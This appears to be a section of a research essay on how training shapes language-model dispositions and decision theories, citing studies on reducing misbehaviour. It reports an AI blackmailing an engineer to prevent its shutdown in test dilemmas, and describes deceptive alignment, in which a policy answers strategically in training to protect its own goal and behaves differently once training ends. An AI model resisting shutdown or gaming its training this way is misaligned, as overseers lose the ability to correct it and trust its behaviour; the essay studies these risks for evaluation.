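The red-door agent is an early example of what researchers later called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019 as a thought experiment. Recent work on language models has measured how training in one setting affects behaviour in another.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent its shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong. The rate of misbehaviour across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and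 with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

Good results on the tests did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on dilemmas close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model that received such training, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

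Training on material quite unlike the tests generalised better. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has no temptation to resist. Training on this dataset matched the best result above with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best overall in an older version of the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and act, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

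The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This shows that a trained policy can keep a disposition from an earlier stage even after training by a later optimizer that didn't create it.

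Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits the view that the model's starting point determines its behaviour where training hasn't selected for any particular behaviour. However, the researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

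Training against specific failures can also generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These failures all had public benchmarks, so the result may be weak evidence about dispositions that are harder to measure. Lindsey lists generalization among the subjects Anthropic's interpretability team now studies, and writes that the company increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment.

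None of this work tests decision theories directly. The blackmail dilemmas test whether a model behaves ethically, and a causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner with the same values could get the same result. If decision theories generalise in a similar way, training a model to take one box in a hundred stories about boxes might not change how it behaves towards its copies, while training it on the arguments for one-boxing might change both its choice of boxes and its behaviour towards copies. But training Kimi on 32 stories did shift its answers to abstract questions, so narrow training can have broad effects here too. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of training for decision theories.

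### When the policy models its own training

A capable policy might understand how training changes it and choose its actions accordingly. In what Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, the policy pursues the optimizer's objective in training only as a means to some goal of its own. Turner expects a policy with its own goal to forgo reward when getting it would reinforce behaviour that works against that goal. For example, a robot that cares about clearing away trash would leave the reward button alone, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would later clear away less trash.

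The credit rule explains much of this difference. Under whole-policy selection, a policy survives by scoring well, by whatever means, so it preserves its goal by collecting as much reward as it can. Under action-level credit, a high reward strengthens the behaviour that earned it, so a policy that acts to preserve its goal has a reason to forgo reward for behaviour that would work against that goal if repeated.

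In the Kimi experiment, a policy could have preserved a disposition to cooperate by cooperating in every answer, because the optimizer reinforces nothing when all 16 sampled answers agree. If each answer cooperates with probability 0.99, all 16 do so in about 85% of groups, compared with about 19% at a probability of 0.9. Nothing suggests that Kimi tried this. But if a policy did, it would be choosing its answers in training for their effect on the optimizer's updates, and it could choose quite differently once it was confident that training had ended.

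### What an evaluator would need to know

A score on a decision-theory test describes the policy at one moment. To predict behaviour in deployment, an evaluator would also need to know how developers trained the policy and how they run it.

- The credit rule: whether the optimizer scored single actions or whole policies, how far ahead it counted rewards, and whether it scored each copy's own result or the team's. Decisions about which version to release belong here too.
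- The training environments: whether any episodes contained predictors, copies of the policy or situations that it couldn't tell apart, and how common they were. If there were none, a high return is no evidence for one theory over another, and tests from before reinforcement learning become more important.
- Memory: what the policy can remember within a task and from one task to the next, and whether copies can read each other's notes. With a shared record, keeping server time today can cost a copy help tomorrow, so even a causal reasoner has grounds to cooperate. A test without that record would predict the wrong choice.
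- Further updates: whether ratings or task results from deployment change the weights, and how often the developer replaces the model. If they do, the evaluator should repeat the tests after updates, and include problems on which the credit rule and the policy's present reasoning point in opposite directions, because those are where its behaviour is most likely to change.
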